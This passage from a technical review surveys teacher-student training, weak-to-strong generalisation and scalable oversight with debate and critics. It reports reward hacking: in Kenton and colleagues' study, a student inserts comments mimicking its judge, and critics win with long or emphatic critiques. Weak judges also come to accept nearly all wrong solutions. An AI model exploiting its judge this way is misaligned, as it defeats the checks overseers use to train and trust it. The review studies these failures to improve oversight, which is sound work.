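| Hard problems and SOAR's problems | 1.7% | 18.9% | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

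Sundaram and colleagues explain that the untrained model sometimes succeeds because a problem it has failed 128 times may still be within its reach. If the model solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and its pass@32 is about 8%. The rise from 7.5% to 18.9% therefore doesn't show that the student learned to solve problems it had no chance of solving before. The untrained model's success rate almost doubled each time its attempts doubled, so it might have reached 18.9% with about a hundred attempts.

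SOAR still did better than making four times as many attempts at the hard problems. It also did better than teachers whose reward ignored progress on those problems and was highest for problems that the student solved only occasionally. These teachers' problems became much less varied, and one of the three teachers gave its students little or no improvement. But SOAR's 4.8-point lead over this alternative on MATH is uncertain, because results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5.3 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the alternative.

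Of the promoted problems that SOAR's teacher wrote, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 65% to be well posed but only 33% to have correct answers. The teacher rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers 55% of the time, yet its problems helped the student less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure of a practice problem matters more than its answer. Llama models gained little from random rewards in experiments by Shao, Li and colleagues, so training on meaningless rewards is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Training on the same problems with shuffled answers would test this directly, but the controls don't include such a run.

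The teacher had learned to teach, but it was no better than before training at solving the hard problems itself. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) finds a related difference in distillation. One teacher solved 57.8% of problems from the beginning but only 53.7% when it had to continue a student's unfinished solution. Reinforcement learning on unfinished solutions produced a teacher that was better at continuing them but less accurate when it solved problems from the beginning.

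SOAR needs a lot of compute because every reward requires training several students. One run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU hours, for a model with only 3 billion parameters.

### Making easy tasks harder

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that tasks that are too easy also waste training. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in instruction following, where tasks have no single correct answer. The student has 1.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model serves as both tutor and judge.

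Before each pass through the training tasks, the tutor compares two of the student's answers to each task. If it finds no difference in quality, it adds one requirement to the task and gives the judge matching criteria. For example, one task asked for a friendly email reminding an employee that absences of more than two days require a doctor's note, and all of the student's answers scored 100. After the tutor also required the email to name the company policy, scores on the original criteria fell to an average of 92.5, with a standard deviation of 14.9, so GRPO again had differences to learn from.

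| Student's training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Copying the tutor's own answers | 46.1 |
| Judge's scores on the original tasks | 50.5 |
| Judge's scores, with criteria adapted to the student | 51.0 |
| Judge's scores, with tasks adapted to the student | 52.0 |

The student learned from the tutor's tasks and scores, but the tutor's answers made it worse. Choosing the right tasks also seems to matter. On a slightly different average, the student scored 1.1 points lower when the tutor added requirements to every task, and 0.4 points lower when the choice of tasks was random or based on a larger model's answers instead of the student's own. These differences are small, and the reported uncertainty covers repeated tests but not repeated training runs.

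Kim and colleagues argue that the tutor's ability to tell two answers apart, rather than its ability to write them, limits the student. They do not test this, because they do not compare the student's scores with the tutor's own. The tutor also acts as the judge, so the student could still learn to exploit its errors.

### Reading the marking criteria

In Grad2Reward, a frozen copy of the student judged answers using marking criteria. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) also gives a frozen copy the criteria, but uses it as a teacher for on-policy distillation. Only the copy sees the criteria for each medical or scientific question. The loss is a compromise between forward and reverse KL.

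The teacher's only advantage is the list of criteria. Adding the list to the prompt raised the scores of four Qwen models by 31 to 46 points out of 100. On new questions without the list, training raised the students' scores by an average of 8.8 points in medicine and 3.5 in science, or about 20% and 11% of the teacher's advantage. One likely reason the students gained so much less is that each question has its own criteria. A student can learn to mention risks more often, but not which risks the next list will contain. Tang and Yang similarly found that skills passed to the student but facts mostly did not.

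Rezaei and colleagues also gave the teacher a model answer, written using the criteria, instead of the criteria. The students' best scores fell from 27.4 to 25.3 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.8 to 34.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. A single answer shows only one way to meet the criteria and may miss some of them.

The alternative is to have a judge score the student's answers against the same criteria. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, GRPO gave average gains of 5.9 points in medicine and 4.5 in science, including tests from outside the training data. Self-distillation gave gains of 6.1 and 4.9, but the differences are too small to be clear from single training runs. GRPO needed about 1.0 million judge calls in medicine and 1.6 million in science, while self-distillation needed none. With a stronger judge, GRPO did better than self-distillation in science, with a best score of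 39.2 compared with 35.9, and about equally well in medicine.

The 7-billion-parameter model's medical answers scored higher after training but contained a larger share of false claims, as judged by another language model. That share was 30.5% before training, 35.1% after self-distillation and 45.1% after GRPO. Both trained models also made more claims per answer, perhaps because the criteria rewarded them for covering more points.

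### Corrections from a model that is worse on average

A model that is worse overall can still be right where a better model is wrong. Suppose a specialist gets 80 of 100 cases right and a general model gets 60 right, including 8 of the specialist's 20 failures. Following the general model in only those 8 cases would raise the specialist's score to 88, but it is difficult to know which cases they are.

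Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agentic Coevolution*, use correct labels to find them during training. Their specialists recommend products, predict the functions of proteins or rank crystals by stability, and had already reached the point where ordinary training no longer helped. The general model is an agent built on Gemma4-E4B, a small language model from Google. The agent sees a case and the specialist's predictions but not the label, and proposes its own ranking. Its contribution is:

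contribution = quality of the agent's answer − quality of the specialist's answer

The training program computes both qualities from the label, and the agent trains only on answers with a positive contribution. The agent's results help determine which cases the specialist practises on next, but the specialist learns from the correct labels, not from the agent's answers. An automatic search adjusts the information the agent receives and the rules for choosing training cases. The final prediction combines both models' rankings.

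The table shows the results when Ye and colleagues removed one part at a time. The toys column gives the share of cases in which the right product was among the first ten recommendations. The other columns use NDCG, which is higher when the right candidates are nearer the top of the list and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Toys | Proteins | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original specialist | 0.0596 | 0.6285 | 0.6388 |
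| Full method | 0.0706 | 0.6745 | 0.6541 |
| Without training the agent | 0.0622 | 0.6520 | 0.6502 |
| Without training the specialist | 0.0641 | 0.6310 | 0.6395 |
| Without the agent's influence on the choice of cases | 0.0662 | 0.6575 | 0.6507 |
| Without the automatic search | 0.0658 | 0.6307 | 0.6500 |

Before training, the best weight for the agent in the combined prediction was zero, so its unchecked answers added nothing. The agent became useful once training had selected its successful answers. For crystals, almost all of the gain disappeared when the specialist stopped training, so the labels probably accounted for most of the improvement there. The scores measure the two models together and do not show how much better the specialist became when used alone.

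The standard agent raised the protein score by 0.046, a smaller version by 0.001 and a much larger one by only 0.005. The agent's general ability therefore does not predict how much it helps, although the settings may have suited the standard agent best. A protein model and a language model are also more likely than two language models to make different mistakes. The juries in Yue and Vance's experiments helped little because their members often rejected the same correct answers.

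### Which kinds of help need ground truth

| Source of help | Example | Ground truth needed |
|---|---|---|
| A known answer | Cetin and colleagues | The solution to every problem the teacher explains |
| Marking criteria | Rezaei and colleagues | None, but each training question needs good criteria |
| A measured effect on the student | Sundaram and colleagues | Answers to the hard problems, but not to the practice problems |
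| Better-ordered tasks | Kim and colleagues | None if a judge scores the answers |
| Complementary errors | Ye and colleagues | Labels to identify the agent's useful answers |

Several methods combine these sources. The teacher model in Cetin et al. has the answer, but its reward also depends on its effect on the student. SOAR chooses better practice problems by measuring progress on hard ones. MAPPA's coach uses both known answers and tool results.

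A judge could replace the known answers in some of these measurements. For example, SOAR's teacher could earn its reward whenever a judge scored the student higher on the hard problems. But the teacher might then learn to write practice problems that train students to exploit the judge.

Neither of the two methods without ground truth produced a student that clearly surpassed its teacher. Kim and colleagues' adapted tasks improved on ordinary training with a judge by only 1.5 points. Rezaei and colleagues' students did better than their teacher would without the criteria, but far worse than it could with them.

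However, not every problem the student practises on needs a known answer. SOAR's teacher on MATH learned from the student's progress on just 359 hard problems with known answers. A developer with a few hundred such problems could use a similar method to generate practice material, even if no available model can reliably solve those problems.

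## Weak-to-strong generalisation: when the student is the larger model

People may one day have to supervise AI models more capable than they are. Researchers study this situation now by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the future system. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the most widely studied way for a student to surpass its teacher, but most of the ability comes from the student.

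### The experiments of 2023

The standard design comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI. It compares three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. The strong student is a large pre-trained model fine-tuned only on the supervisor's labels.
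3. The strong ceiling is the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a formula equivalent to:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

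Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by a factor of about ten million in pre-training compute. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was as good as GPT-2. Adding a loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, plain fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap, and no method worked well on every task.

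Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student learned in pre-training. They also give two reasons why weak labels may work less well on future models. Today's models were pre-trained on a great deal of human work at the level the experiments test, while superhuman knowledge may be less accessible. Future models will also probably be good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones, so they may copy their supervisors' errors more easily.

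The experiments also used ground truth. The supervisor learned from correct labels, and the team checked its methods against such labels many times during development, although it left GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of those checks.

### Why a student can be better than its labels

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor. Their theorem covers regression, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth:

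student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is geometric. Suppose the student can only represent points on a horizontal line, the truth is the point (0, 0) on that line, and the supervisor's labels are at (3, 4). Training moves the student to (3, 0), the point on the line nearest the labels. The squared error falls from 25 to 9, and the difference of 16 is the squared distance between the trained student and the labels. The student still learns the horizontal part of the supervisor's error, but not the vertical part, because it cannot represent it.

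The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth and that training finds the best fit to the labels. The functions available to the student must also form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two available functions is available. The set is convex if training changes only the model's last linear layer. If the student can only approximate the truth, or has limited data, the bound becomes slightly looser. A student flexible enough to reproduce every label has a misfit of zero, so the theorem does not guarantee it any gain. In the team's experiments, the measured gain was close to the misfit.

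The other main account, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), concerns classification. According to the summary in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the student inherits the supervisor's errors unless the structure of the data lets it correct them. Suppose a supervisor labels ten very similar film reviews and gets two wrong. A student that treats similar reviews alike cannot fit all ten labels, so it will tend to follow the eight correct ones. If the supervisor gets all ten wrong, the student has no correct labels to follow. The account assumes that the student gives similar examples similar answers, and that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Pre-training matters because it determines which examples the student treats as similar.

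### The role of pre-training

If the extra ability comes from pre-training, a student with too little pre-training should not surpass its supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken at different stages of pre-training. Supervisors with about 1 billion parameters labelled which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not surpass their supervisor, but later versions did, and their accuracy then levelled off.

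The students did better when a linear classifier could separate good answers from bad ones using the model's internal features. In one setting, how well the classifier separated them explained about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy. But the correlation is partly built into the design, because each student was itself a linear classifier on top of a frozen model.

Yao and colleagues also prove a result for an artificial problem in which a model must find one direction in a very high-dimensional space. From a random start, it learns almost nothing from the available data, even with correct labels. Pre-training can put it close enough to the right direction for weak labels to move it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. The proof assumes that the strongest pattern in the pre-training data is relevant to the task and that the supervisor's bias is limited. It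 also represents pre-training by principal component analysis, a statistical procedure much simpler than training a language model. They acknowledge that other researchers have proved weak-to-strong gains without pre-training under different assumptions.

In the team's simulations, the student overtook its supervisor, then slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level as training continued. Zhong and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in the performance of small agents trained by much larger teachers, so early stopping can matter whether the student or the teacher is larger.

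### Weak critics

A supervisor that gives poor labels might still give useful advice. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, first tested this without any training. A strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. For IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and GPQA Diamond, they used a strong model with 14 billion parameters and a critic with 3.8 billion. For AIME, the sizes were 8 billion and 1.7 billion.

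| Test | Pass@1, no critique | Pass@1, weak critique | Pass@16, no critique | Pass@16, weak critiques | Pass@16, misleading critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | – |

In the last column, the strong model received a critique that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one, if the team could find one. On IFEval, even these critiques produced most of the improvement, so the strong model probably gained mainly from having a second try. On GPQA, the content of the critique mattered more. The AIME critic solved only 40% of the problems itself, but the strong model still improved after its critiques. The gain in pass@1 was small, at two problems out of 60.

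The team then trained strong models to work without the critic by having them imitate a frozen copy that saw the critique. On 121 science questions, a 4-billion-parameter student with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but finished at 39.3%, about one question better than it started. On IFEval, the 14-billion-parameter student improved from 61.6% to 68.7% and kept nearly all of the gain.

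These students' training relied on ground truth as well as the weak critic, because Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. A training run on correct revisions made without a critic would show how much the critic contributed, but they report none.

### Passing on what reinforcement learning changed

Ordinary on-policy distillation works badly when the student is already better than its teacher, because it pulls the student down towards the teacher's level. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, instead use two versions of the teacher, from before and after reinforcement learning:

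reward for a token = log(teacher's probability after) − log(teacher's probability before)

The new method also uses the usual KL penalty. Suppose there are two possible next steps, and reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of the better one from 0.2 to 0.4. The student already gives that step a probability of 0.6, which ordinary distillation would lower to 0.4. With a penalty weight of 1, the new method multiplies the student's probability of each step by the teacher's probability after reinforcement learning divided by its probability before (0.4/0.2 and 0.6/0.8), then rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises the student's probability of the better step to 0.8.

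The teacher in the main experiments had 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (reinforcement learning) | 28.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The last two students were better than the trained teacher from the start and still improved. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher lowered R1-Distill-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to about 50%. In both sets of experiments, the students received ground truth only through their teacher.

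The method can also save compute. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 5,100 GPU hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 10,200 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the smaller model's improvement to the larger one added only about 32 GPU hours, and the larger model did better than it did after 1,500 steps of direct reinforcement learning. But the best KL penalty strength varied between pairs of models, and a higher reward did not always mean better answers.

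Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use the change in the teacher only to speed up the student's own reinforcement learning. They split each update to the student's token scores into a part along the direction of the teacher's change and a part at right angles to it:

new update = 1.5 × part along the teacher's direction + other part

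The first part can point with or against the teacher's change, and the method strengthens it either way. So if checked answers favour a step that the teacher learned to avoid, the student moves towards that step faster. The scores in the next table are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how fast a student learned as well as its final score. The students had 8 billion parameters in mathematics and logic and 14 billion in programming, and their teachers were about half as large.

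| | Mathematics | Logic and puzzles | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 |
| Reverse distillation | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 |

On one set of logic puzzles, a teacher that solved 29% helped its student solve about 88%. Unlike Feng and colleagues' students, these students practised on problems with checked answers throughout.

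Park and colleagues also tried Feng and colleagues' method on three of their tasks. The larger student models averaged 37.8, below their teachers' 44.0 and the 45.7 from ordinary distillation. These students started below their teachers, whereas two of Feng and colleagues' three students started above theirs. Park and colleagues also kept the original paper's settings, which may not have suited the new models.

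As with reward extrapolation, accidental changes in the teacher can hurt the student's performance. On one puzzle, reinforcement learning had made the teacher's answers much shorter. The student also shortened its answers and stalled at 52.5%. When the team measured the teacher's change from a later point in training, after most of the shortening, the student reached 89.5%.

### Choosing which labels to trust

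Uzunoğlu and colleagues improve the weak labels by discarding those that are probably wrong. A small network predicts whether each of the teacher's answers is correct from the teacher's internal state at the end of that answer. They train the network on questions with known answers, then use it to select labels for new questions. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples.

| Task | Teacher → student | Teacher | Student before | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
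|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B → 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

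On general knowledge and mathematics, the students were already far better than their teachers before training, so surpassing the teacher means little. The selected labels worked almost as well as correct ones, which is more informative. Filtering helped OLMo2-13B a great deal on general knowledge but added only 0.6 points in mathematics.

In chess, students trained on trusted labels sometimes beat students trained on correct ones, mainly because the filter chose more useful puzzles. When the team replaced the teacher's moves on the selected puzzles with the official solutions, the largest Qwen student still scored 43.6%. Training a series of increasingly large students, each taught by the one before, raised the final score to 48.2%. But the filter needs known answers to similar questions, and it worked less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to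 chess.

### When preferences change

A reward model is a kind of judge whose scores other models may later train on, so it has to work outside the data it learned from. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the labels of much smaller supervisors. They used three sets of judgments about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each student on the other sets in its category.

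Students' gains over their supervisors on familiar data did not always carry over to new data. A Llama student trained on the UltraFeedback dataset beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on that dataset but by only 0.6 on judgments Anthropic collected. A method that keeps the student's internal features close to their pre-trained state raised those gains to 2.3 and 4.4 points. The method did not help in every case, and one Qwen student still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

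However, the weak labels caused only a small part of the problem. With plain weak-to-strong training, students scored on average 6.4 points below the ceiling on new sets, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.2 of those points to weak supervision. Most of the rest would have remained even if the labels had been correct. These students also beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on new sets, usually by a few points.

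PGR is also unreliable when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor. In one experiment, the gap was less than 0.1 points, so a gain of 0.8 points gave a PGR of about 10.

### How this differs from coaching

| | Larger student, weaker supervisor | Small student, larger coach |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the unused ability? | Mostly the student, from pre-training | Mostly the coach, though the student may have some that it rarely shows |
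| Where does the gain come from? | Labels that bring out what the student knows | The coach's knowledge, ground truth, or more reliable use of the student's own ability |
| Which errors can the student undo? | Scattered errors, and errors that it cannot represent or that conflict with what it knows | Mostly random errors, because it has less knowledge of its own to set against repeated ones |

Much of the MAPPA mathematics team's improvement may have come from ability it already had, as with a weak-to-strong student. But its coach was the more capable model and saw the correct answers, so the experiment does not show that a small student can correct a coach's mistakes.

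PGR also breaks down when the teacher is the larger model. Suppose a coach scores 80%, its small student 50%, and the same student 60% when trained on correct answers. The formula gives (50 − 80) / (60 − 80) = 1.5, which looks better than perfect although the student is the worst of the three. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a version that works for students of any size:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (student trained on correct labels − untrained student)

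For example, the answer key raised the score of Yue and Vance's Llama student by 3.0 points. The student's own majority vote raised it by 2.2 points, recovering 73% of that gain. The judge that accepted half of the answers lowered the score by 6.4 points, a recovery of −213%.

### What carries over to a small student

Model size does not appear in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, so a small student can also avoid its teacher's errors if it can represent the right answer but not the errors. In one of their experiments with little data, the less flexible model was the "strong" one because it had better internal features. But a small model can easily learn simple errors, such as Egashira and colleagues' rule that any answer containing "Certainly" is correct.

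Filtering labels does not require a larger student either. OLMo2-1B improved from 43.1% to 50.5% on general knowledge after training on its own trusted answers. Training it on correct labels gave 49.6%, so it may mostly have learned how to answer this kind of question. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test students smaller than their teachers.

Training a student to favour its own predictions over the teacher's labels is riskier when the student is small. It helps only where those predictions are better than the labels, which is more likely if the student has more knowledge than the teacher. Similarly, a student needs enough knowledge to fix the problem itself when it revises an answer after a vague critique.

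Park and colleagues tested reverse distillation directly on small students with 8-billion-parameter teachers. The scores are again averages over training:

| | 1.7-billion student, AIME 2024 | 0.6-billion student, logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.3% | 64.5% |
| Student before training | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GRPO | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 29.8% | 20.2% |
| Reverse distillation | 33.6% | 49.4% |

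Reverse distillation worked best for both students, but neither average came close to the teacher's score. The method failed with another 1.7-billion-parameter student, which had not learned to follow instructions. Most of that student's answers to the logic puzzles were invalid, so there was usually no update to strengthen. The student stayed below 20% with reverse distillation but reached 40.5% with ordinary distillation, which does not depend on successful attempts. Park and colleagues suggest starting such students with a short period of distillation or supervised fine-tuning.

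## Scalable oversight: supervising a student that has passed its coach

A coach usually starts out better at the task than its student, but if coaching succeeds in the strong sense, the student overtakes it. Nothing in the training program signals when this happens, so the student keeps learning from the coach's scores. Those scores are still of some use at first, but they may get worse as the student improves, and no better supervisor is available to correct them.

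The people in charge also see the student mainly through the coach's scores, because a training run can involve thousands of actions that nobody reads. Li and colleagues ask what should train the coach itself, and suggest a stronger outside model, measured outcomes, or human feedback on the coach's decisions. The first option is available only while a stronger model exists. Li and colleagues leave open whether coaches and agents could improve together without outside supervision.

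### Letting the student help its overseer

One proposal is to make the overseer improve along with the student. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a person oversees a model with the help of copies of that same model:

1. The person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
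3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. The model trains to give that answer directly, without the splitting.

The improved model then helps with harder questions in the next round. The method requires the person and several copies of the model together to do at least slightly better than one copy alone. As long as they do, the student never overtakes its overseer, because the overseer is the person working with copies of the student.

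One of the team's test tasks is to find where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle many times. To find its position after six shuffles, the overseer asks where it is after three, then where an item in that position goes after three more. A model that can handle three shuffles can therefore help train one that handles six.

On five tasks of this kind, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. A program took the person's place, and a second model learned to imitate how the program split questions. Learning this took 6,000 to 24,000 requests to the program, depending on the task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

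The experiments did not test the hardest part, working out how to split a question, because the program already knew how to split every one. It also received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, so the training contained some ground truth. Whether people can split up a task such as comparing two transit plans for a city remains untested. Errors can also build up. If a model is right 95% of the time and an answer depends on two of its results, both will be right only about 90% of the time.

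*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as a safeguard, the assisted person also inspects the model whenever the training target changes. MAPPA's coach, by contrast, stays fixed and gets no help from the agents it scores.

### A judge weaker than its student

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a student beyond the level of its fixed judge. The judge, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the new competition-style mathematics problems used for testing. The student, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the student's reward was the share of votes in favour.

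| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge and a critic | 74.7% | Holds |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

The judge therefore trained students that were 6 and 8 points better than itself, without ground truth. But the student was the larger model, so most of the gain probably came from ability it already had, as in weak-to-strong generalisation. Without a critic, the student kept its full gain only if training stopped at the right moment, and finding that moment requires correct answers.

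With the judge alone, the student's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The student had learned to add comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The same student model also served as the critic, arguing that each solution was wrong. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so if six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Adding the critic recovered 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. If the baseline is instead the judge's own accuracy, as in weak-to-strong research, the share recovered is 56% without the critic and 76% with it.

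The critic exploited the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though the critic still used bold type and capitals. A short critique may also be unable to explain a subtle mistake. In a separate test with known answers, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge, so the judge's willingness to accept a sound argument was also a bottleneck.

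The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, and the student then hacked it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique.

Judges stronger than their students have also failed, so a judge's being weaker does not fully explain hacking. In Wang's experiments, most of the judges were larger than their students, and the students never clearly improved. One judge was smaller, with 0.6 billion parameters to the student's 1.5 billion, but solved about as many problems (58.5% against 61%). It came to accept 99% of the student's wrong solutions, and the student's accuracy fell to 46.5%. A judge the same size as the student came to accept 98% of wrong solutions, and accuracy fell to 43%.

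Two other differences may explain why Kenton and colleagues' student improved first. Their judge reasoned before voting, while Wang's judges did not. Kenton's student also had more than 10 points to gain from training on correct answers, far more than Wang's students. The weakened judge doesn't settle the matter, because removing its reasoning both made it worse and widened its gap from the student.

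### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A critic is useful only if it improves the judge's verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured this effect without training any model. A strong model proposed a solution, the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. They mainly compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own solution with no critic.

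The table gives the judge's macro-F1 out of 100, which averages its performance on right and wrong solutions so that a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The scores come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update by the same team.

| Stronger model → judge | Task | Solved alone | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
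| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% → 13% | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% → 29% | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% → 65% | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% → 59% | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% → 52% | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate improved the verdicts by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, which matters because a student learns to exploit such mistakes in training.

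Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better at classifying solutions than the judge is when the judge sees only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had almost no advantage. The stronger model was better at checking than at solving in all five pairings, so that alone isn't enough.

The judge must also check the critic's claims. In the correct debate verdicts that the team reviewed, judges in the successful pairings had checked for themselves at least 91% of the time. In the other two pairings, they had done so 16% to 53% of the time and otherwise mostly summarised what the critic said. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether each matters separately.

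Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. Further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. A supervisor could therefore ask for one independent critique per answer instead of running a full debate.

The June update added mathematics, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight pairings, partly because consultancy is a weak baseline. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 after a debate and 68.2 after consultancy, but 75.0 when given only the solution. The critic here only offset the harm done by the proposer's arguments.

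The update also suggests that judges often follow the critic instead of weighing its claims. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The gap is partly because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. Still, the team thinks much of the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping", in which case the checking found in the transcripts was often too shallow to catch the critic's errors. One reader objected that if the critic is free to agree with the proposer, the method is a more elaborate grader, not an adversarial debate. This matters for a student that has passed its coach, because the critic may be a copy of that student.

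Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested what happens when a model's answers are selected for high scores from a weak judge. It generated 50 solutions to each of 28 difficult questions, then simulated picking the judge's highest-scoring solution from samples of up to 20. This raised accuracy by about 20 points on logic puzzles but lowered it on programming tasks until the researchers added a critic. Selecting the most persuasive critiques made almost no further difference.

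Kenton and colleagues found that critics did have to train. In their preliminary runs, fixed critics worked no better than the judge alone. The findings probably disagree because a student in reinforcement learning has many more chances to discover what a fixed critic misses.

### Oversight across a capability gap

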